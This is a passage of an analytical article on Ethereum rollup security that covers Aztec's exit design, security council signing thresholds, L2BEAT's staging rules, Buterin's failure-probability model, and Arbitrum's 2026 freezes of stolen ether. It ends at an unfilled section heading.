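Developers discussed two opposite remedies in Aztec's GitHub thread *Transfer Rollup Ownership to a Gating Contract*. The opening post proposed lengthening the delay to 60 days for changes that could trap users. Because a withdrawal takes 20 days, users would have 40 days to start one. A reply argued that if nobody could change the exit code, users could leave at any time, even after a harmful vote. Aztec could then shorten the 30-day delay and make repairs faster.

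The developer just-mitch turned the discussion into a formal proposal, *AZIP-2* (2026), and settled on exit code that cannot be changed. An L2BEAT reviewer insisted on treating the token holders as fully malicious, so the proposal also had to close indirect ways of blocking the exit. For example, the token holders could have installed a faulty rewards contract that made every attempt to post a result fail, or raised a cost setting until nobody could afford a transaction. The version adopted in May permanently fixes the addresses of the rewards contracts. It allows one change to the cost setting every 30 days and limits each increase to 50%. Twelve maximum increases would still multiply the setting by about 130, but users would have most of a year to notice.

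By October 2026, L2BEAT's *Aztec Network* listed the rollup at Stage 2 with an exit window of "∞". The delay after a successful vote had fallen from 30 days to two, although the whole procedure still took at least 12 days. The "∞" means that users' permission to leave doesn't expire, but using it can be expensive. If the regular operators censor a user, someone must, as a last resort, put up 332 million AZTEC tokens, about 3% of the total supply, and wait to be randomly selected before they can process the withdrawal.

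On 27 July, within two weeks of the switch to version 5, Aztec's developers found a flaw in the new design that might let an attacker construct a valid-looking proof for a transaction the network should reject. Aztec acknowledged in its 7 August notice, *Alpha V5 Proving System Vulnerability*, that it could not determine whether anyone had already done so. Users were free to leave, but an attacker could have taken their deposits first.

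Version 5's contracts could not be changed, so Aztec had to deploy a new rollup. Token holders switched to it on 26 October, 91 days after the discovery. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, in *以太坊隱私Layer 2 Aztec推Tierra升級 修補V5嚴重漏洞、證明速度翻倍* (2026), reported a spokesperson's explanation that the whole network had to upgrade together and no central operator could change it alone. The formal procedure took only 12 of the 91 days, so shortening the delay was not enough to make this repair fast.

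Unchangeable exit code can also be flawed. In June 2026, a thief took about $2.15 million through the escape hatch of an old Aztec bridge, according to Protos' *Aztec Network hit by second hack this week* (2026). Aztec had retired the bridge years earlier, and its code was unchangeable too.

Leaving an old version also requires people to keep running it. Aztec planned to fund version 5 for about 30 days after the new version's public launch on 3 November, so that users could move their assets. After that, users' right to leave has no deadline, but they depend on operators who may have little reason to keep running the old version.

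## How many council members must fail, and when is a council safer than code alone?

Aztec took 91 days to replace a flawed proof system, while Scroll's security council repaired a bug within a day. But the same speed would let a corrupt council steal deposits before anyone could withdraw them. Whether users are safer with such a council depends on how many members must fail before it does harm, and on how likely the code is to fail without it.

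### Forcing a change and blocking a repair

In a council with a k-of-n threshold, k members can put a harmful change into effect by signing it, and n − k + 1 members can block a repair by refusing to sign. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) describes the first three councils in this table, and the fourth is hypothetical.

| Threshold | Used by | Members who can force a change | Members who can block a repair |
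|---|---|---|---|
| 6-of-8 | Celo | 6 | 3 |
| 9-of-12 | Arbitrum | 9 | 4 |
| 10-of-13 | Optimism | 10 | 4 |
| 13-of-13 | Nobody | 13 | 1 |

In a council of n members, the number needed to force an upgrade and the number needed to block one always add up to n + 1, so raising the threshold makes blocking easier. If the threshold rises from 10-of-13 to 13-of-13, a thief needs three more accomplices to force an upgrade, but a single member who refuses to sign, loses a key or can't be reached can stop a repair.

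Some rollups require a second approval, which changes both numbers. On Optimism, an upgrade needs approval from ten of the 13 council members and from the OP Foundation. A thief would have to corrupt the foundation as well as the council, but the foundation can block a repair on its own. Celo has the same arrangement between its council and cLabs, the company that develops the chain.

In an emergency, seven of the nine members of Taiko's council can upgrade the contracts immediately. An ordinary upgrade needs only five, but it takes effect after a delay during which token holders can veto it. Blocking an ordinary upgrade takes five refusals, compared with three for an emergency upgrade. The delay partly makes up for the lower approval threshold.

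### Paying members to do nothing

The theft that L2BEAT found possible under OP Mainnet's earlier design required the OP Foundation to bribe only four of the 13 council members to stay idle. Getting a malicious upgrade signed would have required bribing ten members, and each would have been harder to bribe because everyone can see who signed. L2BEAT points out that nobody can tell whether a member who doesn't sign objected or was just unavailable. A member who takes a bribe to stay idle therefore risks much less than one who signs a malicious upgrade.

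Idle members can hinder an attacker as well as help one. Arbitrum's council can veto upgrades that token holders have approved, but a veto needs nine of its 12 members, so four absences can prevent it. L2BEAT counts this as a strength because the company behind the rollup cannot easily use the council to overrule the voters. But if an attacker bought enough tokens to win a vote, the same four absences would let the malicious upgrade through, and users would have to rely on their ten-day exit window.

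Under the current Stage 1 principle, an idle minority cannot enable a theft unless the code also has a bug. L2BEAT's proposal that Stage 1 rollups must work even if the council is permanently inactive would go further, because users would no longer depend on a few council members for routine tasks. The only commenter to reply to L2BEAT objected that this is a test for Stage 2. The commenter argued that Stage 1 should mean an honest majority of the council can rescue the rollup, and suggested adding a Stage 3 for protection from a malicious council. The thread has been inactive since 22 December 2025, according to L2BEAT's forum index.

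### Why L2BEAT chose 75%

Before December 2023, L2BEAT accepted a 50% threshold. A council needed at least eight members, half of them from outside the organisation that ran the rollup, and at least two outsiders had to agree to any action. In a post explaining the change (translated into Chinese as *深度解读 L2 Stages 框架与安全委员会新标准*), L2BEAT's Luca Donno argues that a 50% threshold gives the proof system no influence, because overriding it is no harder than preventing an override.

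Donno measures that influence by treating the proof system as a council member who always votes against an override. In a 7-of-8 council, seven members must agree to override the proof system, so two can prevent it. This is equivalent to giving the proof system five votes in a 13-vote body that decides by simple majority. Either side needs seven votes, and the proof system supplies five of those against an override.

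For any council, the calculation is:

proof system's votes = k − (n − k + 1) = 2k − n − 1

total votes = n + (2k − n − 1) = 2k − 1

proof system's share = (2k − n − 1) / (2k − 1)

The proof system has 3 of 11 votes (27.3%) with a 6-of-8 council and 1 of 9 (11.1%) with a 5-of-8 council. Its share is 29.4% with a 9-of-12 council and 20% with an 8-of-12 council.

L2BEAT wanted Stage 1 to be halfway between control by people and control by code. The proof system would decide everything with about half of the votes, so L2BEAT set its minimum share at half of that, 25%. Solving the formula for this share gives k ≥ 2n/3 + 1/2. A very large council would need only slightly more than two-thirds of its members, and 14-of-20 qualifies with 25.9%. L2BEAT instead chose a flat 75% threshold because it is simpler and councils are usually small. Both rules give the same threshold for councils of 8, 12 or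 16 members.

The halfway point is a convention that doesn't depend on how often councils or proof systems fail. A higher share of votes for the proof system does not always make users safer. A 13-of-13 council gives the proof system 48% of the votes, but one absent member can prevent the repair of a fatal bug.

Donno's post also has an example that uses failure rates. In an imaginary council of 15 members, the chance that at least four fail is 10%, at least eight 1%, and at least 12 0.1%. The proof system has a 20% chance of failing. With a threshold of 12, it takes 12 members to force a change but only four to block a repair, so the total risk is about 0.1% + 20% × 10% = 2.1%. With a threshold of eight, it takes eight members to do either, and the risk is about 1% + 20% × 1% = 1.2%. The lower threshold is safer for this rollup, but the higher one would be safer if the proof system's chance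 of failing were below 10%.

### Counting organisations instead of keys

These calculations count members, but one organisation may hold several keys. The old rule about outsiders offered little protection against this. If a council had only two outsiders, the organisation could push through a malicious upgrade by corrupting both, however many keys its own staff held. Donno also cites a clash between the crypto project Multichain's team and Chinese law enforcement, and a court order against another project, Oasis. People in one organisation or country face the same legal pressure, so they may give way together.

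L2BEAT now counts all of one entity's addresses as a single member. A 6-of-8 council in which one company holds three keys therefore fails the 75% test, because four of its six entities can force a change. The company can't upgrade the rollup alone, but it can veto any repair, because the other members hold only five of the six keys needed.

L2BEAT's calculation can miss such a veto. Suppose a council has ten keys and needs eight signatures, and one company holds three of the keys. The council then has eight entities, and the company needs five of the others to sign with it. Six of eight is exactly 75%, so the council meets both numerical requirements. But if the company refuses to sign, only seven keys remain, and no repair can go through. L2BEAT might still object when it judges whether the members are diverse enough, since that part of the assessment has no formula.

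The documentation for Base, a rollup run by the US crypto exchange Coinbase, states a related condition that Stage 1 requires a blocking group outside the main operator. This prevents the operator from forcing an upgrade by itself, but not from blocking one.

Base counts Coinbase as one of 12 entities, nine of which must approve an upgrade. This avoids the problem of one entity holding multiple keys, so merging keys by entity doesn't change the number of approvals needed. But the 11 others include a former member of Coinbase's legal team, a former core contributor to Base and several companies whose products run on it. Base also lists "strong alignment with Base's mission and values" among its selection criteria. These facts don't show that the members would sign a harmful upgrade, but they make it less plausible that the members decide independently of Coinbase and of one another.

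### Buterin's model

*The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) calculates when a rollup should give its council less power. Buterin assumes that each member has a 10% chance of "breaking", independently of the others. A broken member both signs harmful changes and refuses to sign repairs. The rollup has a single proof system, which fails with probability p.

At Stage 0, a 4-of-7 council can overrule the proof system at any time. If four or more members break, they can do whatever they like. If fewer break, at least four honest members remain, and they can correct any error in the code. The quality of the proof system therefore makes no difference. To find the chance that at least four of seven break, the model adds up the chances of exactly four, five, six and seven:

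35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ = 0.002728

A Stage 0 rollup fails with probability 0.2728%.

At Stage 1, the model uses a 6-of-8 council. Six broken members can force a false result even if the code works, and the same kind of sum puts the chance of this at 0.0000234. Three broken members can't force anything, but they can block a repair if the proof system fails. The chance that at least three of eight break is 0.0381, which the model multiplies by p. At Stage 2, the council plays no role in this model, so the rollup fails whenever the proof system does. The three risks are:

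Stage 0: 0.002728

Stage 1: 0.0381p + 0.0000234

Stage 2: p

If p is the chance that the proof system fails, Stage 1 is safer than Stage 0 when 0.0381p + 0.0000234 is less than 0.002728, so p must be below about 7.1%. Stage 2 is safer than Stage 1 when p is less than 0.0381p + 0.0000234, so p must be below 0.0000234 / 0.9619, or about 0.0024%. By this calculation, a team should keep its council until p is below one in 41,000.

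Between these two values, the council is useful because a theft requires two failures at once. The proof system protects users from most corrupt councils, and the council can repair most proof system failures. With p at 1%, Stage 2 fails 1% of the time and Stage 1 only 0.04%.

### When members fail together

Buterin acknowledges that members are not really independent, since they could collude or fall victim to the same threat or hack. The post gives no number for this, but it is easy to add one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all members break together, and that otherwise they break independently as before. Each member's own chance of breaking rises only from 10% to 10.9%. The risks become:

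Stage 0: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.002728 = 0.0127

Stage 1: 0.01 + 0.99 × (0.0381p + 0.0000234) = 0.0377p + 0.01002

Stage 2: p

Stage 2 is now safer than Stage 1 when p is below 0.01002 / 0.9623, or about 1.04%. This threshold is roughly 430 times the earlier one. The boundary between Stage 0 and Stage 1 stays at 7.1%, because the joint failure adds the same risk to both.

| p | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 0, with joint failure | Stage 1, with joint failure | Stage 2 |
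|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 1.27% | 1.38% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.27% | 0.19% | 1.27% | 1.19% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.04% | 1.27% | 1.04% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.006% | 1.27% | 1.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 1.27% | 1.00% | 0.001% |

A larger council barely helps. The chance that enough members fail independently to force a change is 0.0023% for a 6-of-8 council and less than 0.00002% for a 9-of-12 council, but the 1% chance of a joint failure remains. Once the chance of a joint failure is well above 0.0024%, it roughly determines when to drop the council's power to override the code. If the members have a 5% chance of failing together, the boundary for dropping that power is 5.2%. Above about 7%, Stage 1 is never the safest choice.

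This weakens the case for keeping a powerful council on a mature rollup, but the case for having one on a new rollup still holds. If p is 5%, a Stage 1 council reduces the risk from 5% to 1.2%, even with the joint failure included.

Buterin argues that correlated failures make Stage 1 more attractive relative to Stage 0, which is true if the failures are concentrated inside the company that runs the rollup. Suppose the company supplies four of the seven council members at Stage 0 and five of the eight at Stage 1, and there is a 1% chance that all its people fail together. At Stage 0, they can then steal the deposits without help. At Stage 1, they also need one of the three outsiders, and the chance that at least one outsider has failed is 27%. Under these assumptions, Stage 1 is safer than Stage 0 whenever p is below about 22%, and Stage 2 is safest below about 0.29%. Outsiders reduce the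 danger only if whatever corrupts the company's people doesn't also corrupt them.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale when one company holds several keys. Suppose one company holds three of the keys in the 6-of-8 council, and each of the six entities has a probability p of 10% of failing. The chance that failed members can block a repair rises from 3.8% with eight independent members to 10.8%, mostly because the company can block one alone. The chance that they can force a change rises from 0.0023% to 0.086%. This council is safer than the Stage 0 council only if p is below 1.7%, compared with 7.1% for eight independent members.

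It is unclear how likely a joint failure is in practice. L2BEAT reports that attackers often use deception or malicious software against people who hold signing keys, but that no such attack had succeeded against a rollup's security council by July 2026. At least one member usually examines each proposal in some depth. On Scroll, members often found errors in the guides the company had prepared for them, and L2BEAT once found an incorrect permission that had to be fixed before the upgrade. But rollup councils are few and recent, so their record doesn't rule out a risk of 1%.

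Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, also called its committee a security council. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (Garcia, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an attacker took over the council's powers and stole about $280 million. According to the security firm BlockSec, the attacker got two of the five signers to approve malicious transactions in advance, probably without understanding them. Drift is not a rollup, and two signatures are far fewer than L2BEAT requires. Still, a single campaign deceived both signers, while a model that assumes members fail independently would count this as two unrelated failures.

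L2BEAT describes how an attacker could deceive a whole council by faking an emergency, so that members hurry to sign a supposed repair without checking it properly. If they all use the same instructions and software to examine the transaction, an error in either could mislead them all.

The model also gives every failure the same weight, although some cost far more than others. The security firm Hacken counted 67 incidents in the crypto industry between April and June 2026, 44 of them caused by smart contract bugs. But Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security Report* (2026) attributes 88.3% of the $764 million stolen to compromised keys, signers and infrastructure. Two attacks of nearly $290 million each account for most of that money, so the percentage could be very different in another quarter.

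### Can a council act in time?

In Buterin's model, an honest council always repairs a broken proof system before anyone exploits it. But according to L2BEAT, Arbitrum's council takes at least 24 hours on average to act, because its members check proposals independently. An optimistic rollup's challenge period gives the council several days to react, but a rollup that accepts validity proofs may release stolen funds much sooner.

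A council's speed can matter more than how many of its members fail. Suppose Stage 1's 6-of-8 council acts too late half the time, while the smaller Stage 0 council is always fast enough. If members fail independently, Stage 1's risk becomes about 0.52p + 0.0000234. Stage 1 is then safer than Stage 0 only if p is below about 0.5%, down from 7.1%.

Buterin regards slow signing as the main argument against launching directly at Stage 1. He proposes letting any single council member delay withdrawals for one or two weeks, which would give the others time to meet the threshold. If each of eight members has a 10% chance of breaking, there is a 57% chance that at least one is broken, so a broken member would often hold this power. The harm would be limited to a delay, provided a member could not keep renewing the delay.

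L2BEAT prefers to give the power to pause to someone outside the council. The operator can stop the system within minutes, and the council can then examine the problem without rushing. On Optimism, the foundation can pause the chain for up to six months. The council can end the pause early, and the foundation needs the council's approval to pause again. Scroll gave any three of its 12 council members the power to pause. In 2023, Donno had suggested a lower threshold for pausing and unannounced drills to test whether members could sign in time.

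### Using the council to settle disagreements

The choice between a powerful council and none comes partly from the assumption that a rollup has one proof system. With two, the council could be limited to choosing between their answers when they disagree. Buterin mentions this design but leaves it out of the calculation.

Suppose each of two proof systems has an independent 1% chance of failing. Both fail 0.01% of the time. Exactly one fails 1.98% of the time, and a 6-of-8 council then has to choose the correct result. The council may be unable to choose if three or more members are broken, which happens 4.8% of the time, including the 1% chance that members fail together. The total risk is 0.01% + 1.98% × 4.8%, or about 0.1%. A Stage 1 council with the same members and one such proof system has a risk of 1.04%. Members failing together adds much less risk with two proof systems because a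 corrupt council has no power while they agree.

Proof systems can also fail together. Buterin's *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* warns that several validity proof systems may share faulty code. An attacker could also find a flaw in one and keep it secret until a flaw turns up in another. Buterin therefore proposes combining validity proofs, optimistic challenges and a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that certifies which program it ran. A result becomes final immediately if both the validity proof and the hardware support it. If only one does, the result must also pass a seven-day optimistic challenge.

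Ishmaev and colleagues likewise recommend at least two independent implementations that check each other, and strict limits on emergency powers. Base has moved in this direction, so Buterin's formula for a single proof system no longer describes it. According to Base's *Faster Withdrawals*, a result backed by both protected hardware and a validity proof becomes final after one day, while a result backed by only one of them takes five days.

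### Why nobody knows p

Researchers keep finding serious flaws in the software that many rollups use for validity proofs. Much of it consists of zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which run ordinary programs and prove that the programs ran correctly.

*Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs) by generating pairs of programs that should give the same result and by injecting faults into their execution. It found 11 bugs in three of them, including one that earned a $50,000 reward even though auditors had already examined the code. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports another 14 previously unknown flaws in production zkVMs, all of which could let a system accept a false result. The developers confirmed and fixed all 14.

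These findings make a p as low as 0.0024% hard to believe for a young system, but they don't establish its actual value. Fixing a bug removes one flaw, but finding it suggests there may be others. A count of bugs also doesn't show how many an attacker could have used against a particular rollup.

Observing rollups that haven't failed would not settle the question either. Being 95% confident that p is below 0.0024% would require observing about 123,000 independent proof systems with no failures. About 290 would be enough for 1.04%, but even the survey by Ishmaev and colleagues covered only 129 projects, and shared code makes the projects' records less informative. Failures can also go unnoticed. Aztec couldn't tell whether anyone had exploited the flaw it found in version 5.

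Buterin doesn't say whether the 10% chance of a member failing applies to a year or to the rollup's whole life, so it is also unclear what period p should cover. The two probabilities must cover the same period to be comparable. They may also change differently over time. The longer the code is used without anyone finding a bug, the less likely it is to have one, while members can lose keys or accept bribes in any year.

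The risk that someone breaks the underlying mathematics is easier to calculate. The Ethereum Foundation has set a target of 128-bit security for systems that prove Ethereum's own transactions, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*. At that level, the best known attack on the mathematics would take about 2¹²⁸ operations, which is out of reach. But an attacker who finds a programming error doesn't need to break the mathematics.

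L2BEAT reproduces Buterin's chart beside its explanation of the stages and warns that the probabilities are subjective. Buterin wanted L2BEAT to show audits and the maturity of each proof system next to the grade. L2BEAT has been researching a separate measure of security from bugs, but reviewing audits for so many projects is difficult. In August 2026, it introduced an "ossification score" (listed in L2BEAT's *Publications*), which uses a dataset of past exploits to measure how code hardens as it secures money over time. The score could eventually provide better evidence about p than a guess, although each upgrade replaces some of the tested code with new code.

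## What does a good grade leave out?

In April 2026, the security council of Arbitrum One, a Stage 1 rollup, took 30,766 ether out of an address without the owner's key. The owner was almost certainly a thief, and the council broke none of L2BEAT's requirements. But nobody could have predicted from the grade when the council would act or against whom. The grade also leaves out bugs and the powers of the companies that issue many of the tokens people hold on rollups.

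### How the council took the ether

The ether came from a theft on 18 April. KelpDAO, a crypto project, issues a token called rsETH against ether that its users deposit. The bridge that carried rsETH between blockchains relied on a single verifier, according to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Travers Smith. Attackers got the verifier to confirm a false message and received 116,500 unbacked rsETH, worth about $292 million. They used the tokens as collateral to borrow about $236 million in ether, and moved part of the proceeds to Arbitrum One.

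Messages from Ethereum reach Arbitrum One through a contract called the Inbox. In a post on the forum of the Arbitrum Foundation, the council describes how it used this contract:

1. It upgraded the Inbox to a version with one extra function, which could send a message in the name of any address.
2. It sent a message in the name of the thief's address, transferring the ether to a holding address.
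3. It restored the old code.

All three steps happened in a single Ethereum transaction. The address ended up empty, although the thief still had its key. The proof system did not prevent this because Arbitrum One treats whatever arrives through the Inbox as genuine.

The council's post dates the freeze to 11:26 pm Eastern on 21 April, which is a day late. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the same time on 20 April, and The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) was published an hour after that time.

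The upgrade was also easy to miss afterwards. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), about a later use of the same method, explains that the Inbox's code was the same before and after the transaction. The temporary change appears only in Ethereum's event log.

### What users could have known

L2BEAT had published that nine of the council's 12 members, exactly the 75% that Stage 1 requires, can upgrade the contracts without giving users time to leave. The freeze was also consistent with the Stage 1 principle, which allows such a majority to block a withdrawal indefinitely. Four members could have prevented the freeze by refusing to sign, but nobody outside the council had a say, and users got no notice.

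Travers Smith concludes that the power was part of Arbitrum's governance design, but that users may not have known about it. People expect the issuer of a dollar token to be able to freeze it, but they tend to see a rollup as infrastructure, closer to Ethereum itself. L2BEAT's wording may have contributed to the surprise. The Stage 1 principle is about withdrawals, so readers have to work out for themselves that a council able to replace any contract can also act as any user.

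L2BEAT does not appear to have commented publicly on the freeze. Its next change to Stage 1, nine days later, shortened the challenge period but did not change the council's powers. The freeze gave no reason to lower Arbitrum's grade, because the council could do the same things with nine signatures before and after it.

### Should the council have done it?

*Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* (Capozzalo and Russo, 2026) collects arguments from both sides. Investigators had linked the theft to North Korean hackers, and supporters of the freeze pointed out that the money was on its way to a sanctioned state and that the council had left ordinary users alone. The investor Haseeb Qureshi wrote that "decentralization is not a suicide pact." Another supporter argued that it would be worse to have the power and pretend not to.

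The council could redirect the ether without a vote of Arbitrum's token holders by upgrading the Inbox again and sending a message in the name of the holding address. Supporters also stressed that the council needed such a vote, but that requirement is a promise rather than a technical limit.

Critics worried less about this thief than about the next target, who could be a dissident or anyone a court names. Michael Egorov, of the exchange Curve, argued that a chain whose council can freeze anyone is not neutral infrastructure. On the council's forum, several people who approved of the freeze complained that there were no published criteria for when the council may act this way or who may ask it to.

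Capozzalo and Russo propose fixing the triggers in advance. The council could freeze only funds that a published tracing standard links to a sanctioned party, and the freeze would end automatically unless token holders ratified it by a deadline. A contract could enforce the deadline, provided the council could not replace that contract too. But no contract can check whether a thief works for North Korea. That part of the rule would help people judge the council's decision afterwards, but the council could still ignore it.

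### What happened to the money

Aave, the main lending platform the thieves had borrowed from, joined KelpDAO and others in asking token holders to release the ether for the victims. The ether would have been the largest contribution to a relief effort that already had more than $311 million in pledges, according to Unchained.

On 1 May, lawyers for people with old terrorism judgments against North Korea obtained a restraining notice that barred Arbitrum's token holders from moving the ether. They claimed it as compensation, arguing that North Korea had stolen it. Supporters of the freeze had used the North Korean link to justify it, and that link was now the basis for blocking the money's return. According to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026), Aave replied that a thief does not own what he steals and that nobody had proved who the thief was.

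Token holders backed the release on 7 May with 182.2 million votes, about 91% of the total, according to index.vn. The next day Margaret Garnett, a federal judge in Manhattan, allowed the transfer, but the restraint would still apply to the ether once Aave's company held it, yyctrader reported in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. She refused to cancel the notice or to make the creditors post a $300 million bond. On 13 May she asked for more legal argument and moved the hearing to June, according to OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave’s Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026). She had not yet decided who owned the ether.

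These events partly support the critics. No court ordered the council to freeze anything, but a court order would have achieved nothing while the thief held the only key. Once Arbitrum's token holders controlled the ether, a court could tell them what to do with it.

In 2023, the English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis, a crypto application, to recover stolen assets by using a flaw in its own code. Travers Smith expects that courts may also make orders against people who take part in governing rollups. The firm also warns that investigators could mistakenly trace stolen funds to an innocent person's address, and that person might then have a claim against whoever took the assets.

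### Capacity and conduct

L2BEAT grades a capacity, meaning what a given number of people can do to the system. Conduct is what they actually do with it, and the grade does not predict that. Arbitrum's council used its emergency power at least three times in 2026, for quite different purposes:

| Completed | What the council did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Took 30,766 ether linked to the KelpDAO theft | Two to three days after the theft |
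| 24 May | Repaired a flaw in a governance contract, with no funds at risk | 66 hours after the foundation reported it |
| 30 October | Took 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's voting token, linked to a theft from the exchange Binance | About four hours after most of the theft |

The people who hold the power also change. A month after the April freeze, token holders elected six of the council's 12 members, according to DEXTools' *Arbitrum DAO Elects New Security Council May 21, 2026* (2026). A forecast of the council's behaviour would need revising after every election and every relevant court ruling, but anyone can check what the council is able to do by reading the contracts.

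This is a good reason to grade capacity. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, because a council waiting to steal a large enough sum looks the same as an honest one until the theft. But conduct still matters to some users, such as those who fear being mistaken for a thief. The two freezes showed them that this council will take assets from individual addresses as well as repair code. L2BEAT could list each council's past interventions beside the grade without changing how it calculates the grade.

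Such a list would also show how long people wait to get their assets back. Binance asked for the October funds on 5 November and expected the procedure to take about 49 days, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). Releasing the funds requires another temporary upgrade of the Inbox, this time approved by token holders. Binance promised to cover any legal costs or losses the council members incurred, without limit, and to stop if a court forbade the transfer.

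The vote reached quorum on 2 December and was due to close two days later, followed by a delay of at least 18 days, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). A court in Abu Dhabi had issued an injunction in November. The council needed four hours to take the assets, and an innocent owner might wait two months to get them back unless the council reversed its decision.

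### Decentralisation is not security

The stages measure decentralisation. L2BEAT explains that they can be read as a measure of security against people with special permissions, but only for a rollup with no bugs. They reflect overall security only if each team gives up control at the moment its own people become more dangerous than its code. Buterin tries to calculate this moment with a model, but no stage requires a team to wait for it.

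A system can earn a good grade for limiting upgrade power and still put users' deposits at risk. L2BEAT correctly graded Aztec's version 5 as Stage 2 because no committee could take users' deposits, but a flaw in that version might have let an attacker take them with a forged proof.

A single verifier controlled whether new rsETH could appear, so the KelpDAO theft needed neither a bug in a rollup nor a corrupt council. A rollup's proof system and exit window don't protect holders from a verifier with that control. L2BEAT would never accept a council with one member, but its stages apply to the rollup and not to every application's bridge.

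### Companies that can block users

The issuers of dollar tokens can block any wallet that holds them. After the theft from Binance on 29 October, Tether froze $971.1 million of its token USDT within 37 minutes of the main withdrawals, and Circle froze $823 million of USDC three minutes later. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports these figures from the analytics firm TRM Labs. Together, the two companies froze nearly 60 times the value of the assets that Arbitrum's council took, which were worth about $31 million at prices a few days later. They acted several hours before the council, and neither needed nine signatures from separate organisations.

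Together, the issuers and the council froze about 44% of the stolen money, according to figures from the analytics firm Elliptic cited in Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). Much of the rest was in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer.

An issuer has the same power on a Stage 2 rollup. If Circle blocks an address, the owner can still submit a forced transaction, and the rollup will process it. But the transaction calls Circle's token contract, which rejects the transfer, so the owner still can't move the money even though the rollup hasn't censored them.

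Identity checks can also shut people out. Kinto, which once had a Stage 1 grade, admitted only users who had passed an identity check, so access depended on the firms that ran the checks as well as on the security council.

### Separating token escrows from the grade

An escrow is a contract on Ethereum that holds the original tokens while their equivalents circulate on a rollup. L2BEAT currently counts most escrows built by the rollup's own team when it assigns a stage. Under its October 2025 proposal, it would grade only the messaging system, and most of these escrows would no longer count.

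L2BEAT also considered a harder case than Facet's single-key escrow. The rollup Linea planned to reach Stage 2 while earning interest on users' ether by lending it to Ethereum's validators. Validators can lose this ether as a penalty for breaking the network's rules, so Linea would no longer be able to guarantee that every user would get their ether back. L2BEAT found no way to make this escrow meet Stage 2. Under the current approach, the escrow would keep the whole rollup from reaching Stage 2, even if the messaging system met every requirement.

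Ether also pays the fees on Linea, and the proposal makes an exception for escrows that hold a rollup's fee token. If someone could upgrade such an escrow without notice and block deposits, users might be unable to get the ether they need to pay for a withdrawal. An escrow for any other token affects only the people who hold that token.

High fees can trap users even when the escrow is sound. On some rollups the operator collects all the fees, so it can fill blocks with its own transactions at no real cost and drive up the price for everyone else. L2BEAT calculates that on a rollup with a target of 50 million gas per block, an operator with 1,000 ether could raise the cost of a simple transfer to 0.42 ether, and one with 10,000 ether could raise it to 4.2 ether. L2BEAT has not decided how much this should count when it assigns stages.

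One commenter described a related problem on Base, which can process 150 million gas per second but allows only 1.667 million for forced transactions. If Coinbase switched off the normal operator, Base would lose 98.9% of its capacity when users would want to leave.

The proposal would make the grade describe the messaging system more accurately but make it less useful to people who read only the grade. A rollup could be at Stage 2 while most of its users held a token whose escrow had much weaker protection.

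### How much do people hold through the graded bridge?

Gelato, a company that runs more than 50 rollups for customers, tried to measure which assets people hold. Its proposal, *Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)*, divides the value on a rollup into three classes. Canonical assets are locked in the rollup's own bridge on Ethereum. External assets, such as USDC, depend on a separate issuer or bridge. Native assets, such as ARB, originate on the rollup itself.

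| | Canonical | External | Native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum One | 28.0% | 49.0% | 23.0% |
| Base | 26.5% | 42.0% | 31.5% |

The figures cover about a month and come from public dashboards that Gelato had built on Dune, a service for analysing blockchain data. The split between external and native assets is debatable because L2BEAT classes USDC as native, but this does not affect the canonical share of 28%.

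The canonical share depends on prices, however. ARB made up 93.5% of the native assets on Arbitrum One, or about 21.5% of all value there. If its price halved, the canonical share would rise from 28% to about 31% without anyone moving a token. The trading platform Hyperliquid also had a large influence because it kept its users' USDC on Arbitrum One. Gelato attributes most of the rollup's value to Hyperliquid.

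Gelato also found that 99.7% of the addresses moving assets to or from Arbitrum One used external bridges. This measures something different from the 28% figure. External bridges are popular because they avoid the week-long wait for withdrawals. Someone who uses one to bring ether to Arbitrum One relies on it for a few minutes, then holds ether backed by the rollup's own bridge.

The rollup gives USDC holders some security, contrary to the proposal's claim that it gives them none. The rollup's records determine which address holds which tokens, and whoever can change those records can reassign the tokens. Arbitrum's council did this in October with ARB, a native asset, and the same method works on any token that an address can transfer. People who hold USDC on Arbitrum One therefore depend on both Circle and the council. For about three-quarters of the value on these two rollups, the stage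 covers only part of what holders must trust.

Gelato's own score would not fill this gap. It gives 20% of the weight to the canonical share, 30% to how quickly users can force a transaction, 20% to how quickly results become final, and the rest to bridge use and native assets. It then multiplies the total by zero at Stage 0 or 1 and by one half at Stage 2, so every Stage 1 rollup scores zero whatever its users hold.

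One commenter asked why a rollup should lose points because people create cheap collectibles on it, and why Stage 2 rollups that still have a council should get any credit. Gelato replied that a low score can be acceptable for such uses, and that the credit for Stage 2 was debatable. The breakdown by asset is more informative than the score because it lets users see who else can block the tokens they own.

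## Have the grades changed what projects do, and can they be gamed?

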